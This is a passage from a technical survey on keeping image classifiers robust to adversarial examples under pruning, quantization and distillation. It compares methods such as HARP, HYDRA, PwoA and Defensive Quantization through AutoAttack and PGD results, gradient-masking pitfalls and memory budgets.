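| ResNet-18, FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| ResNet-18, smallest weights with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| ResNet-18, smallest weights | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
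| VGG-16, HARP | 45.09% | 42.83% | 41.21% | 42.02% |
| VGG-16, FlyingBird | – | 43.95% | 44.47% | 40.49% |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 42.78% | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| VGG-16, Ye and colleagues | 41.59% | 39.92% | 38.44% | 31.30% |
| VGG-16, smallest weights with LAMP | – | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |
| VGG-16, smallest weights | – | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods above 40% at 99% sparsity. Both let sparsity differ between layers, which Piras and colleagues think explains their lead. Results with LAMP, which also varies sparsity by layer, support this explanation. Adding LAMP to plain deletion of the smallest weights raised the score of a 99% sparse ResNet-18 by 6.9 points, to within a quarter of a point of Ye and colleagues' much more elaborate method. Several published methods scored lower than this simple combination.

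PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation from the robust original, without adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 pruned this way to 99% sparsity kept 94% of the original's clean accuracy and 59% of its robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had found similar results when they distilled on clean images alone.

Most published robustness figures fell on retesting. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, TwinRep, which writes each weight as the product of two learned numbers, fell from a reported 49.30% under PGD to 42.93% under AutoAttack. RobustBird, which looks for a good sparse network early in training, fell from 49.09% to 43.35%, and FlyingBird fell from 50.97% to 46.49%. Ye and colleagues reported 47.00% for their method at 93.75% sparsity, but it reached only 43.68% on retesting at 90%, an easier level.

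Not all of this is error by the original researchers. Even the unpruned VGG-16 in the HYDRA paper scored 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and retraining also adds variation. The reported absolute robustness was too high, but the reported loss from pruning may be fair, since the full network's score drops too.

The ranking also depends on the size of the attack. Piras and colleagues measured accuracy for HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA over a range of perturbation limits. HARP was best against small perturbations, FlyingBird mostly in a narrow band around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger perturbations.

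### Structured pruning

Deleting whole filters usually costs more. These are the benchmark's AutoAttack results for four methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-18, 75% | ResNet-18, 90% | VGG-16, 50% | VGG-16, 75% | VGG-16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% | 43.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |
| HARP | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% | 40.01% | 39.14% | 35.62% |
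| Ye and colleagues | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% | 39.67% | 37.74% | 31.79% |
| PwoA | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% | 30.15% | 24.91% | 18.39% |

At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues' method loses 6.4 more points of robustness when it removes filters (structured pruning) than when it removes single weights (unstructured pruning), and HARP loses 3.8 more. TwinRep's structured ResNet-18, by contrast, is slightly more robust than its unstructured one, and its 44.30% is within about two points of the best unstructured result at that sparsity. The structured result is more useful for a device that cannot skip scattered zeros.

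HYDRA's scores help little when whole filters are deleted. In Sehwag and colleagues' own test, deleting half the filters of a VGG-16 cut accuracy under PGD attack from about 51% to 38.0%, and deleting 90% cut it to 16.7%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

HARP and HYDRA both keep the weights with the top scores, so a slight change in the scores can swap many weights in or out. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims to make this choice more stable. Before each update, it shifts the scores a little in the direction that most increases the robust loss. It computes the update at this worse point, then removes the shift. This favours scores that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. Fine-tuning applies a similar shift to the weights.

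The table gives clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES.

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.26 / 48.86 | 81.36 / 50.10 | 80.73 / 47.55 | 81.47 / 48.30 |
| 90% | 81.62 / 49.47 | 82.10 / 50.34 | 80.85 / 46.76 | 80.89 / 47.27 |
| 95% | 82.88 / 48.29 | 82.68 / 49.50 | 80.83 / 42.95 | 80.14 / 44.21 |
| 99% | 80.72 / 42.24 | 81.46 / 42.98 | 80.51 / 36.10 | 80.93 / 37.24 |

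S2AP raised robust accuracy in all but one of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, by at most 1.3 points. For HYDRA on ResNet-18, the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Much of the improvement may come from the new fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, S2AP's choice of weights improved HARP's ResNet-18 by less than a point at three of the four sparsities and made it worse at 95%.

At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 had 49.42% robust accuracy before any fine-tuning and 49.47% after, so the choice of which weights to keep accounted for nearly all of its final robustness. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues removed filters from a robust ResNet-18 without retraining, accuracy usually fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

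Piras and colleagues also pruned a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They believe this is the first test of robust pruning on such a network. With HYDRA, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.45% at 20% sparsity to 25.27% at 40%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 63.9%. S2AP added 1.0 to 1.4 points. The network was far less robust than a ResNet-18 with a tenth of its weights, so transformers are not yet a serious option for small robust networks.

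*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed resist FGSM and PGD better than the full networks at nearly every attack strength. To improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the method removes weights that respond to differences in visual style. The paper suggests that attacks exploit the same weights. Both attacks rely on gradients, however, so gradient masking can't be ruled out unless the gain also holds against a gradient-free attack.

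### Where robust accuracy begins to fall

How much robustness a ResNet-18 keeps on CIFAR-10 after pruning depends on the method and the training recipe. In the S2AP experiments, HARP lost almost no robustness between 80% and 95% sparsity, then six points between 95% and 99%. HYDRA's robustness began to drop sharply after 90%. In the earlier benchmark, HARP lost four points at 90% compared with the full network, but no more by 99%. The two sets of HARP results differ by four points at 90% sparsity and by three in the opposite direction at 99%, so exactly how its robustness changes with sparsity is uncertain.

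Robust accuracy usually falls sooner than clean accuracy. The clearest example in the last table is HYDRA, whose robust accuracy fell by 11.5 points from 80% to 99% sparsity while its clean accuracy fell by 0.2. The benchmark includes a full network for comparison for five methods. At 99% sparsity, all five kept a smaller share of the full network's robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy on ResNet-18, and four of the five did on VGG-16. Part of the difference may be a shift in the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

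On ImageNet, the decline starts at lower sparsity. As sparsity rose from 80% to 90%, the robust accuracy of HARP's ResNet-50 fell by more than a quarter, from 33.01% to 24.05%, while its clean accuracy fell by about a tenth, from 61.48% to 54.93%. At 90% sparsity, the network still had about 2.5 million weights, more than twice as many as a ResNet-18 at the same sparsity on CIFAR-10.

A sparsity level is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the starting network and the difficulty of the task. Sehwag and colleagues found that pruning to 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 lowered a WRN-28-10's accuracy under PGD by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for a WRN-28-4, which has about a sixth of the parameters. After pruning, the larger network still had more than 3 million weights, and the smaller one had about 600,000.

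## Quantization-aware adversarial training

Quantization rounds every weight, making each one slightly wrong, whereas pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A robust network can tolerate a good deal of rounding, but exactly how much is hard to say because rounding also interferes with the attacks researchers use to measure robustness.

### Rounding to a fixed number of bits

Uniform quantization spaces the allowed values evenly. For a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and a bit width $n$, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, use

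$$Q(x,n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}$$

At 4 bits, $2^n-1$ is 15, so the allowed values are 1/15 (about 0.067) apart. Rounding 0.42 means multiplying it by 15 to get 6.3, rounding that to 6, and dividing by 15 to get 0.400. The error is never more than half a step, or about 0.033. At 2 bits, only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are available, and 0.42 becomes 0.333. Weights and activations outside the range 0 to 1 need rescaling before and after rounding.

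Post-training quantization applies this rounding once to a finished network. Quantization-aware training stores each weight at full precision, uses a rounded copy whenever the network classifies a picture, and applies the updates to the full-precision weight.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so these updates usually rely on the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

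$$y = x + \mathrm{stopgrad}\big(Q(x) - x\big)$$

When the network computes its output, the two $x$ terms cancel and $y$ equals $Q(x)$. When it computes gradients, "stopgrad" treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Suppose a stored weight of 0.42 receives repeated updates of +0.005. The network still uses 0.400 after the first two updates. The third raises the stored weight to 0.435, past the midpoint between the allowed values 0.400 and 0.467, so the network switches to 0.467.

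Adversarial training fits into this scheme as follows.

1. The trainer rounds the stored weights, and the network rounds its activations as each picture passes through.
2. PGD attacks this rounded network, using the straight-through estimator to get gradients for the pixels.
3. The rounded network classifies the attacked pictures, and the loss measures its errors.
4. The gradient of that loss passes back through the rounding and updates the stored weights.

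The attack therefore targets the network that will run on the device, and not its full-precision original.

### How rounding absorbs or amplifies a perturbation

Rounding can remove a small perturbation or enlarge it. At 4 bits, an attack that moves an activation from 0.38 to 0.42 has no effect, because both values round to 0.400. But an attack that moves it from 0.42 to 0.44 changes the rounded value from 0.400 to 0.467, which is more than three times the original change.

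To find out which effect is larger, Lin and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. They measured how far the attack moved the first layer's activations, relative to their size, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the movement at small limits but increased it above about 3/255, so it is harmful at the usual limit of 8/255.

Later layers can enlarge a perturbation, an effect Lin and colleagues call error amplification. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if each of 28 layers can enlarge a change by 20%, the network can enlarge it by a factor of up to about 165. A perturbation that starts smaller than a rounding step can therefore exceed that step a few layers later.

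Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when a layer neither stretches nor shrinks its input. This keeps perturbations from growing, so they stay small enough for rounding to remove. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Only the activations are quantized, and neither network had adversarial training.

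| Activation bits | Ordinary training | Defensive Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8 / 39.3 | 95.9 / 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 / 30.2 | 95.8 / 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 95.8 / 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 / 14.1 | 95.6 / 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 / 8.5 | 95.6 / 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 / 9.0 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

With ordinary training, rounding activations to 5 bits barely lowers clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by nine points. Defensive Quantization removes that loss. Most of its benefit comes from the penalty it adds to training, which alone raises the 32-bit network's accuracy under attack by ten points, and rounding adds at most 2.7 more.

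FGSM is also a weak attack. Under PGD at 8/255, Defensive Quantization without adversarial training had 4% accuracy, against 1% for the ordinary network. In Lin and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under PGD attacks transferred from another network fell from 64% to 50%, although they report that the method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks. The method looks more useful as an addition to adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 44% to 50%, even with 1-bit activations.

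Rounding the weights introduces an error of its own. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, split the total error in a layer's output into three parts. If $\Delta W$ is the rounding error in the weights and $\Delta x$ the perturbation of the layer's input, then

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W\,x + \Delta W\Delta x$$

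The first term comes from the attack, the second from rounding, and the third is usually small. The rounding term is present even without an attack. When Song and colleagues rounded an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's weights to 3 bits after training, its clean accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84%. Giving extra bits to layers chosen by the Lipschitz constant of $\Delta W$ brought it back to 83.66%.

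They also found that adversarially trained networks generally lose clean accuracy faster than ordinary ones as bit width decreases. Their robustness figures are less informative because the attackers did not know the network's weights, and PGD lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by barely a percentage point.

### Why quantized networks seem more robust than they are

The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who uses its true slope gets a gradient of zero and finds no adversarial examples. This is a form of gradient masking, and researchers have repeatedly mistaken it for robustness.

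Bernhard and colleagues tested binary networks, in which each weight is −1 or +1. None of the networks had adversarial training, so none should have been robust. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10. BIM is PGD without the random start. SPSA and ZOO estimate a gradient using only the network's outputs.

| Attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
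| None | 89% | 88% | 79% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Most of the 66% in the last column is false robustness, because SPSA cuts it to 16% within the same limit of about 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack's 11% is not directly comparable, because that attack has no such limit and its changes to the images were more than twice as large for this network. Binary weights alone gave no false robustness in this test, which makes sense because the weights are constant during an attack and only the rounding of activations interferes with the gradient from the loss to the pixels.

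ZOO's failure shows that a query-based attack can still be unreliable. ZOO changes one pixel value by a tiny amount and measures the difference in the output. If no activation crosses a rounding threshold, the difference is zero, and if one does, the estimated slope is very large. Bernhard and colleagues think SPSA works better because its estimates suit noisy functions.

Binary weights can still cause masking in another way. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) attacked a ResNet-18 with binary weights and full-precision activations, again without adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 26.98%, compared with zero for the full-precision network. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations had 78.01% accuracy, which fell to 59.26% after 20 random restarts.

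They trace much of this to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. Their attack multiplies the network's output scores by a constant $\beta$ before computing the loss. One version sets $\beta$ so that the network neither enlarges nor shrinks gradients on average, then lowers it if the probability of the correct class is still too close to 1. With this change, PGD cut the accuracy of both networks to almost 0%.

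The constant $\beta$ must be chosen carefully. On an adversarially trained binary network, fixing it at 0.1 made PGD much weaker, which raised the measured accuracy under attack from 41.34% to 54.22%.

A sound test of a quantized network needs an attack that passes gradients through the quantizer with the straight-through estimator, a loss that does not vanish when the network is confident, and a query-based attack that does not depend on tiny differences. AutoAttack supplies the last two, since one of its losses does not depend on the scale of the scores and Square Attack searches at random. But if the quantizer's code returns a zero gradient, AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks are useless and only Square Attack is left, which may not be enough. On a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, accuracy was 21.45% under Square Attack alone and 0.03% under the rescaled PGD.

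Attacks transferred from a full-precision network are a useful extra check. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) claims that they often work better against quantized networks than against full-precision ones. Bernhard and colleagues instead found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between bit widths, so a failed transfer attack is little evidence of robustness. But a transfer attack that does more damage than a direct one is a clear warning that the direct attack understates the network's vulnerability.

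The results in *ODG-Q* (Tao and Wong, 2022) call for this warning. Tao and Wong generate attacked pictures in a single step, reuse perturbations from earlier batches, and add a loss that aligns the network's features on clean and attacked pictures. Their 4-bit ResNet-20, which has only about 0.27 million parameters, scored 81.1% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. That would be remarkable, given that the 366-million-parameter WRN-94-16 reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack. However, transferred PGD attacks reduced the small network's accuracy to 46.7%.

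Removing the alignment loss lowered accuracy by 62 points under direct PGD but by only 7 under transferred PGD, so most of the robustness that the loss appears to add is probably gradient masking. Rounding cannot be the only cause of the masking, because the 32-bit version scored 82.5% under the same direct attack.

### Robust accuracy from 32 bits to 4

Studies disagree on whether using fewer bits makes a network more or less robust. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the disagreement to differences in the quantization pipeline, namely whether the network was robust before quantization and whether adversarial training continued. They tested the combinations on one architecture, ResNet-20, with the same bit width for weights and activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, then under PGD at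 8/255.

| Starting weights | Training with quantization | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None (rounded afterwards) | 77.06 / 46.43 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 76.95 / 47.74 | 76.16 / 47.84 |
| Robust | Clean pictures | 90.93 / 0.00 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 88.95 / 0.10 |
| Random | Adversarial | 76.30 / 46.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 72.17 / 45.83 |
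| Robust | Adversarial | 77.46 / 46.34 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.62 / 47.57 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
| Not robust | Adversarial | 70.65 / 41.25 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 64.95 / 50.29 |

The second row matters most in practice. Sixty epochs of ordinary quantization-aware training on clean images removed all the robustness of an adversarially trained network at every bit width, even 32 bits, so the loss comes from the clean training rather than the rounding. An engineer who applies a standard quantization recipe to a robust network may therefore lose all its robustness without noticing, because clean accuracy rises by more than ten points.

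When adversarial training starts from random weights, robustness stays steady at 8 and 6 bits and drops by one point at 4 bits. Clean accuracy drops more, by four points. Starting from robust weights avoids most of that loss, and accuracy under PGD rises by two points as bit width decreases.

In their summary, Li and colleagues say that rounding a robust network after training makes it less robust as the bit width falls, but in the first row robustness rises slightly as the width falls to 4 bits. The claim holds only at 2 bits, where the network failed completely.

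It is also unclear whether the rises are real. PGD is the only attack used for these figures, and a straight-through gradient becomes a worse approximation as the rounding gets coarser. The last row is the most suspicious because accuracy under attack rises by 13 points from 6 bits to 4 while clean accuracy falls.

The conflicting studies also used attacks of different strength. Without adversarial training, every network failed against perturbations of 8/255. At 1/255, rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 33.47 points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7.31. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that rounding absorbs perturbations below about 3/255, though gradient masking could account for some of the gain.

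Li and colleagues also tried training the quantized network to match a robust full-precision teacher, without generating any attacks. When the student started from robust weights, its accuracy under PGD was 48.50% at 6 bits and 45.10% at 4 bits, a drop they attribute to reduced capacity. When it started from random weights, its accuracy was 34.58% at 4 bits and 29.93% at 3 bits. Much of the robustness evidently came from the starting weights, as it did in HARP's pruned networks.

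### Networks with one or two bits

None of Li and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-20s converged with 2-bit weights and activations. ResNet-20 is very small, though, and larger networks have trained successfully with 2-bit activations. Lin and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-18 against PGD on CIFAR-10, then attacked each directly and with examples transferred from a VGG-16.

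| Activations | Clean | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, clipped at 0 and 6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |
| 2 bits, Tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |

The Tanh version passes activations through a smooth S-shaped curve before rounding. Its 71.03% overstates its robustness, since the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one. The clipped version shows no sign of this. It lost 1.6 points under direct PGD and 4.5 points of clean accuracy. Error amplification therefore seems to be a much smaller problem after adversarial training, perhaps because that training already penalizes sharp changes in output from small changes in input.

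Binarizing the weights reduces robustness more. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at full precision and with three methods of binarizing the weights, leaving the activations unrounded. Their strongest attack left the full-precision network with 47.17% accuracy and the binary ones with 39.34%, 40.67% and 42.14%. The binary networks thus kept between 83% and 89% of the full-precision network's accuracy under attack, with one bit per weight instead of 32. These figures are among the most trustworthy for a quantized network because several attacks gave similar results. On the binary network they tested most widely, PGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD and their own attack gave accuracies within a point of each other, and Square Attack was weaker than all three, as expected without gradient masking.

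Much less is known about robust binary networks on ImageNet. Tao and Wong trained a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations that reached 47.3% clean accuracy and 41.9% accuracy under PGD-20 at a perturbation limit of only 2/255. Transferred PGD examples lowered the robust accuracy to 27.7%, so the direct attack was again too weak. But Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in binary ImageNet networks that kept the first and last layers at full precision and added scaling factors to the other layers.

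There appear to be few, if any, AutoAttack results from 2025 and 2026 for adversarially trained quantized networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) covers bit widths from 32 down to 2 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its attacks are adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly, so its results cannot be compared with accuracy at 8/255. Running AutoAttack with straight-through gradients on networks like those of Li and colleagues would show whether a 4-bit network is really as robust as its full-precision original.

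## Distillation, pruning and quantization at equal memory

A developer with 20 MB of memory cannot choose between the three methods by comparing their published scores, because the papers compress different networks. Distillation papers mostly train a ResNet-18 to imitate a wide network, pruning papers mostly prune a ResNet-18, and Li and colleagues quantized a ResNet-20, which has about a fortieth of ResNet-18's parameters. The training data also differ, and most robust accuracies for quantized networks were measured with PGD alone. Even to compare pruning methods with each other, Piras and colleagues had to retrain the networks.

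Distillation cuts both memory and computation, while pruning and quantization may cut only memory. The methods are easiest to compare by the memory that the networks' weights take up.

### Memory for the weights

A network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each takes $pb/8$ bytes. A pruned network also has to record which weights survived. The simplest record is a bitmask, with one bit for every original weight, so at sparsity $s$ the total in bytes is

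$$M = \frac{p}{8}\big((1-s)\,b + 1\big)$$

A WRN-28-10 has 36.48 million weights, which take 146 MB at 32 bits each and 18 MB at 4 bits. At 90% sparsity, the remaining weights take 14.6 MB and the bitmask 4.6 MB, about 19 MB in total. The table gives the same calculation for four networks, in megabytes.

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 90% sparsity, 32 bits | 90% sparsity, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
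| MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 44.7 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | 145.9 | 36.5 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 8.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 184.6 | 46.2 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 10.4 |

A compressed WRN-28-10 can therefore need less than half the memory of a distilled ResNet-18 at full precision. But quantizing the ResNet-18 to 8 bits reduces it to 11 MB, so a fair comparison should use compressed versions of both networks.

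Quantization saves proportionally less memory once a network is sparse, because the bitmask that records the positions of the surviving weights does not shrink. Storing the surviving weights of the WRN-28-10 in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the total by 57%, compared with 75% for a dense network. A more efficient encoding of the positions could shrink the mask to about 2.1 MB at best, and filter pruning needs no mask.

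### Computation and hardware support

The WRN-28-10 has 3.3 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 but needs more than nine times as many multiplications, about 5.2 billion per CIFAR picture against 0.56 billion. Rounding the weights to 4 bits doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, though each can take less compute. With 90% sparsity in every layer, only about 0.52 billion of them involve a nonzero weight, so a device that skipped the rest would do about as many multiplications for the WRN-28-10 as for the ResNet-18.

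Most devices do not skip zero weights. *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) says sparse matrix operations are slow on most hardware, and *PQuantML* (2026) attributes this to irregular memory access. According to *Neural Architecture Codesign for Fast Physics Applications* (2025), NVIDIA's A100 can exploit 2:4 sparsity, a regular pattern in which two of every four weights are zero. The same paper says scattered zeros can bring speedups on ordinary processors and on FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for one task). The 2:4 pattern gives only 50% sparsity, far below the 90% in the table.

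Low bit widths also need hardware support. On NVIDIA's Ampere chips, 4-bit integer arithmetic ran at four times the 16-bit rate, but *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that the next generation dropped fast support for it and the one after added 4-bit floating point instead. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) finds that NVIDIA also cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic about thirtyfold between the B200 and the B300. These are data-centre processors, and a phone's chip may behave differently. For smaller devices, *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) warns that not all microcontrollers and their software can benefit from widths below 8 bits.

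The same review distinguishes the memory that stores the weights from the working memory that holds activations, and notes that pruning is less likely to reduce working memory. An early layer of the WRN-28-10 outputs 163,840 values, two and a half times as many as one in the ResNet-18, and setting scattered weights to zero does not change that number. A network can therefore fit in a sensor's storage but need more working memory than the sensor has.

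### Comparisons within one setup

*Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at equal theoretical compression. With 16-bit weights as the baseline, 50% sparsity corresponds to 8 bits and 75% to 4 bits. For weights that follow a bell curve, rounding to 4 bits produced a squared error of about 1% of the weights' total squared size, while deleting the smallest 75% produced about 28%.

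Quantization also beat pruning in most of Kuzmin and colleagues' tests on real networks, including after fine-tuning. Pruning became competitive only at very high compression, especially in layers with a few extremely large weights, which force quantization to use wide rounding steps. Kuzmin and colleagues didn't count the memory for the mask that records which weights were pruned, which favoured pruning. With a bitmask included, pruning would have to remove 81% of the weights to match the memory use of 4-bit quantization.

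The result covers only clean accuracy, but it probably carries over to robust networks at moderate compression, because adversarial training leaves fewer of the near-zero weights that pruning can remove with little loss of accuracy.

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) tested robustness in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They removed filters from one copy of a ResNet-18 and quantized another to 8 bits, then fine-tuned each copy on clean or adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Removing half the filters leaves roughly a quarter of the weights, because each remaining filter also loses half its inputs, so the two copies take about the same memory. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20. The uncompressed robust network scored 85.77% and 57.93%.

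| Starting network and compression | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, half the filters deleted | 74.95 / 35.31 | 89.31 / 3.26 | 83.18 / 57.13 |
| Robust, 8 bits | 85.64 / 58.08 | 90.75 / 3.98 | 84.31 / 57.23 |
| Ordinary, half the filters deleted | 86.68 / 0.00 | 89.74 / 0.00 | 81.98 / 56.99 |
| Ordinary, 8 bits | 88.23 / 0.09 | 90.75 / 0.01 | 84.21 / 60.03 |

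Quantizing the robust network did not reduce its accuracy, while pruning its filters reduced it by 23 points. Adversarial fine-tuning then brought both networks to almost the same accuracy. When compression is this mild, the method seems to matter much less than what the network is trained on afterwards.

Their larger experiments are less useful for ranking the methods. They compared 80% filter sparsity with 8-bit quantization because a small network had similar clean accuracy at those two settings, but similar accuracy does not mean equal memory. They tested wide residual networks and vision transformers with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The uncompressed, adversarially trained wide residual network reached only 19.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 3.09% on CIFAR-100, so 20 passes of adversarial training had hardly made it robust. The SVHN results are more believable. The full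 network reached 38.37%, the 8-bit version 38.76%, and the version with 80% of its filters removed 35.46%.

Fine-tuning a compressed network is appealing in practice because it is fast. Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned for only three passes, which took about 10 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training. They did not include distillation, and no published experiment appears to give all three methods the same memory and test them with AutoAttack.

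### A robust teacher during pruning

Distillation can also help with pruning and quantization, with the original network acting as a teacher for its own compressed copy. Only two of the 26 robust pruning methods that Piras and colleagues catalogued do this. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, PwoA, for developers who download a robust network but lack the resources to repeat its adversarial training.

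PwoA trains the pruned network to match the original's soft labels on clean images, and adds a penalty that makes each layer's output depend less on the exact image and more on its class. Jian and colleagues pruned a WRN-34-10 whose robust accuracy was 52.61%. The memory figures below assume 32-bit weights and a bitmask. For the last two columns, a fifth of the training images were adversarial.

| Weights kept | Memory | True labels only | Teacher only | PwoA | PwoA, 20% attacked | HYDRA, 20% attacked |
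|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 52 MB | 0.00% | 48.26% | 49.03% | 51.07% | 48.09% |
| 1/8 | 29 MB | 0.00% | 44.87% | 46.09% | 50.07% | 48.09% |
| 1/16 | 17 MB | 0.00% | 42.01% | 43.33% | 48.44% | 47.74% |

When a student network is trained without adversarial images, nearly all the robustness it retains comes from its teacher. Training on the true labels as well can remove that robustness. In a CIFAR-100 test, giving the labels too much weight raised clean accuracy from 60.92% to 78.66% but cut robust accuracy from 26.44% to 0.08%.

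This success seems at odds with the results of Goldblum and colleagues, whose MobileNetV2 kept only 5.46% accuracy under PGD after being distilled from a WRN-34-10 on clean images. The results probably differ because a pruned network starts with its teacher's weights, whereas a new student has to learn a robust function from scratch.

PwoA's lead over HYDRA shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.7 as the network gets smaller. HYDRA was also at a disadvantage because it used the TRADES loss, and this WRN-34-10 had been trained with a different method.

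Jian and colleagues argue that pruning beats training a small network directly. With a sixteenth of the weights, PwoA without adversarial examples was 10.47 points more robust than a narrow WRN with the same parameter count, which puts the narrow network at about 33%. That is a weak baseline, since a MobileNetV2 with fewer parameters reached 47.17% with TRADES in the experiments of Zi and colleagues. The pruned network also needs 50% more memory to store its bitmask.

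The pruned WRN does not outperform distilled students. With a teacher of similar robustness, RSLAD gave 51.49% for a 45 MB ResNet-18 and 50.17% for a 9 MB MobileNetV2, while the best pruned WRN needed 29 MB to reach 50.07%. A ResNet-18 pruned to 90% sparsity using HARP with S2AP did about as well as the MobileNetV2 in 6 MB. These figures come from different papers, and changes in the training recipe have moved RSLAD's score by three points, so the comparison cannot settle which method is best. It does suggest that starting from the widest network available does not guarantee a better small one.

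### A robust teacher during quantization

The evidence for a teacher is weaker in quantization. Under PGD, Li and colleagues' quantized ResNet-20 scored about a point higher at 6 bits when trained with a robust full-precision teacher than with adversarial training, but more than three points lower at 4 bits. Rounding the robust network without further training did nearly as well as training with the teacher at 6 bits and better at 4, although the rounded network used a more flexible set of allowed values.

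The teacher's main advantage over adversarial training may be that it requires less computation and very little data. It avoids generating attacks, a step that increases computation roughly sevenfold. With 1% of the training set, or 500 images, the 6-bit network still reached 47.93% accuracy, within 0.6 points of its accuracy with the full set.

### ATMC and combined compression

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, put three kinds of compression into one adversarial training problem. Besides pruning and quantization, their Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC) uses factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of simpler ones. It writes each layer's matrix as

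$$W = UV + C$$

and limits the total number of nonzero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$ to $k$. If $UV$ is zero, this is ordinary pruning, and if $C$ is zero, it is factorization. Each matrix may also contain at most $2^b$ different nonzero values, where $b$ is the bit width. Training chooses those values, which need not be evenly spaced.
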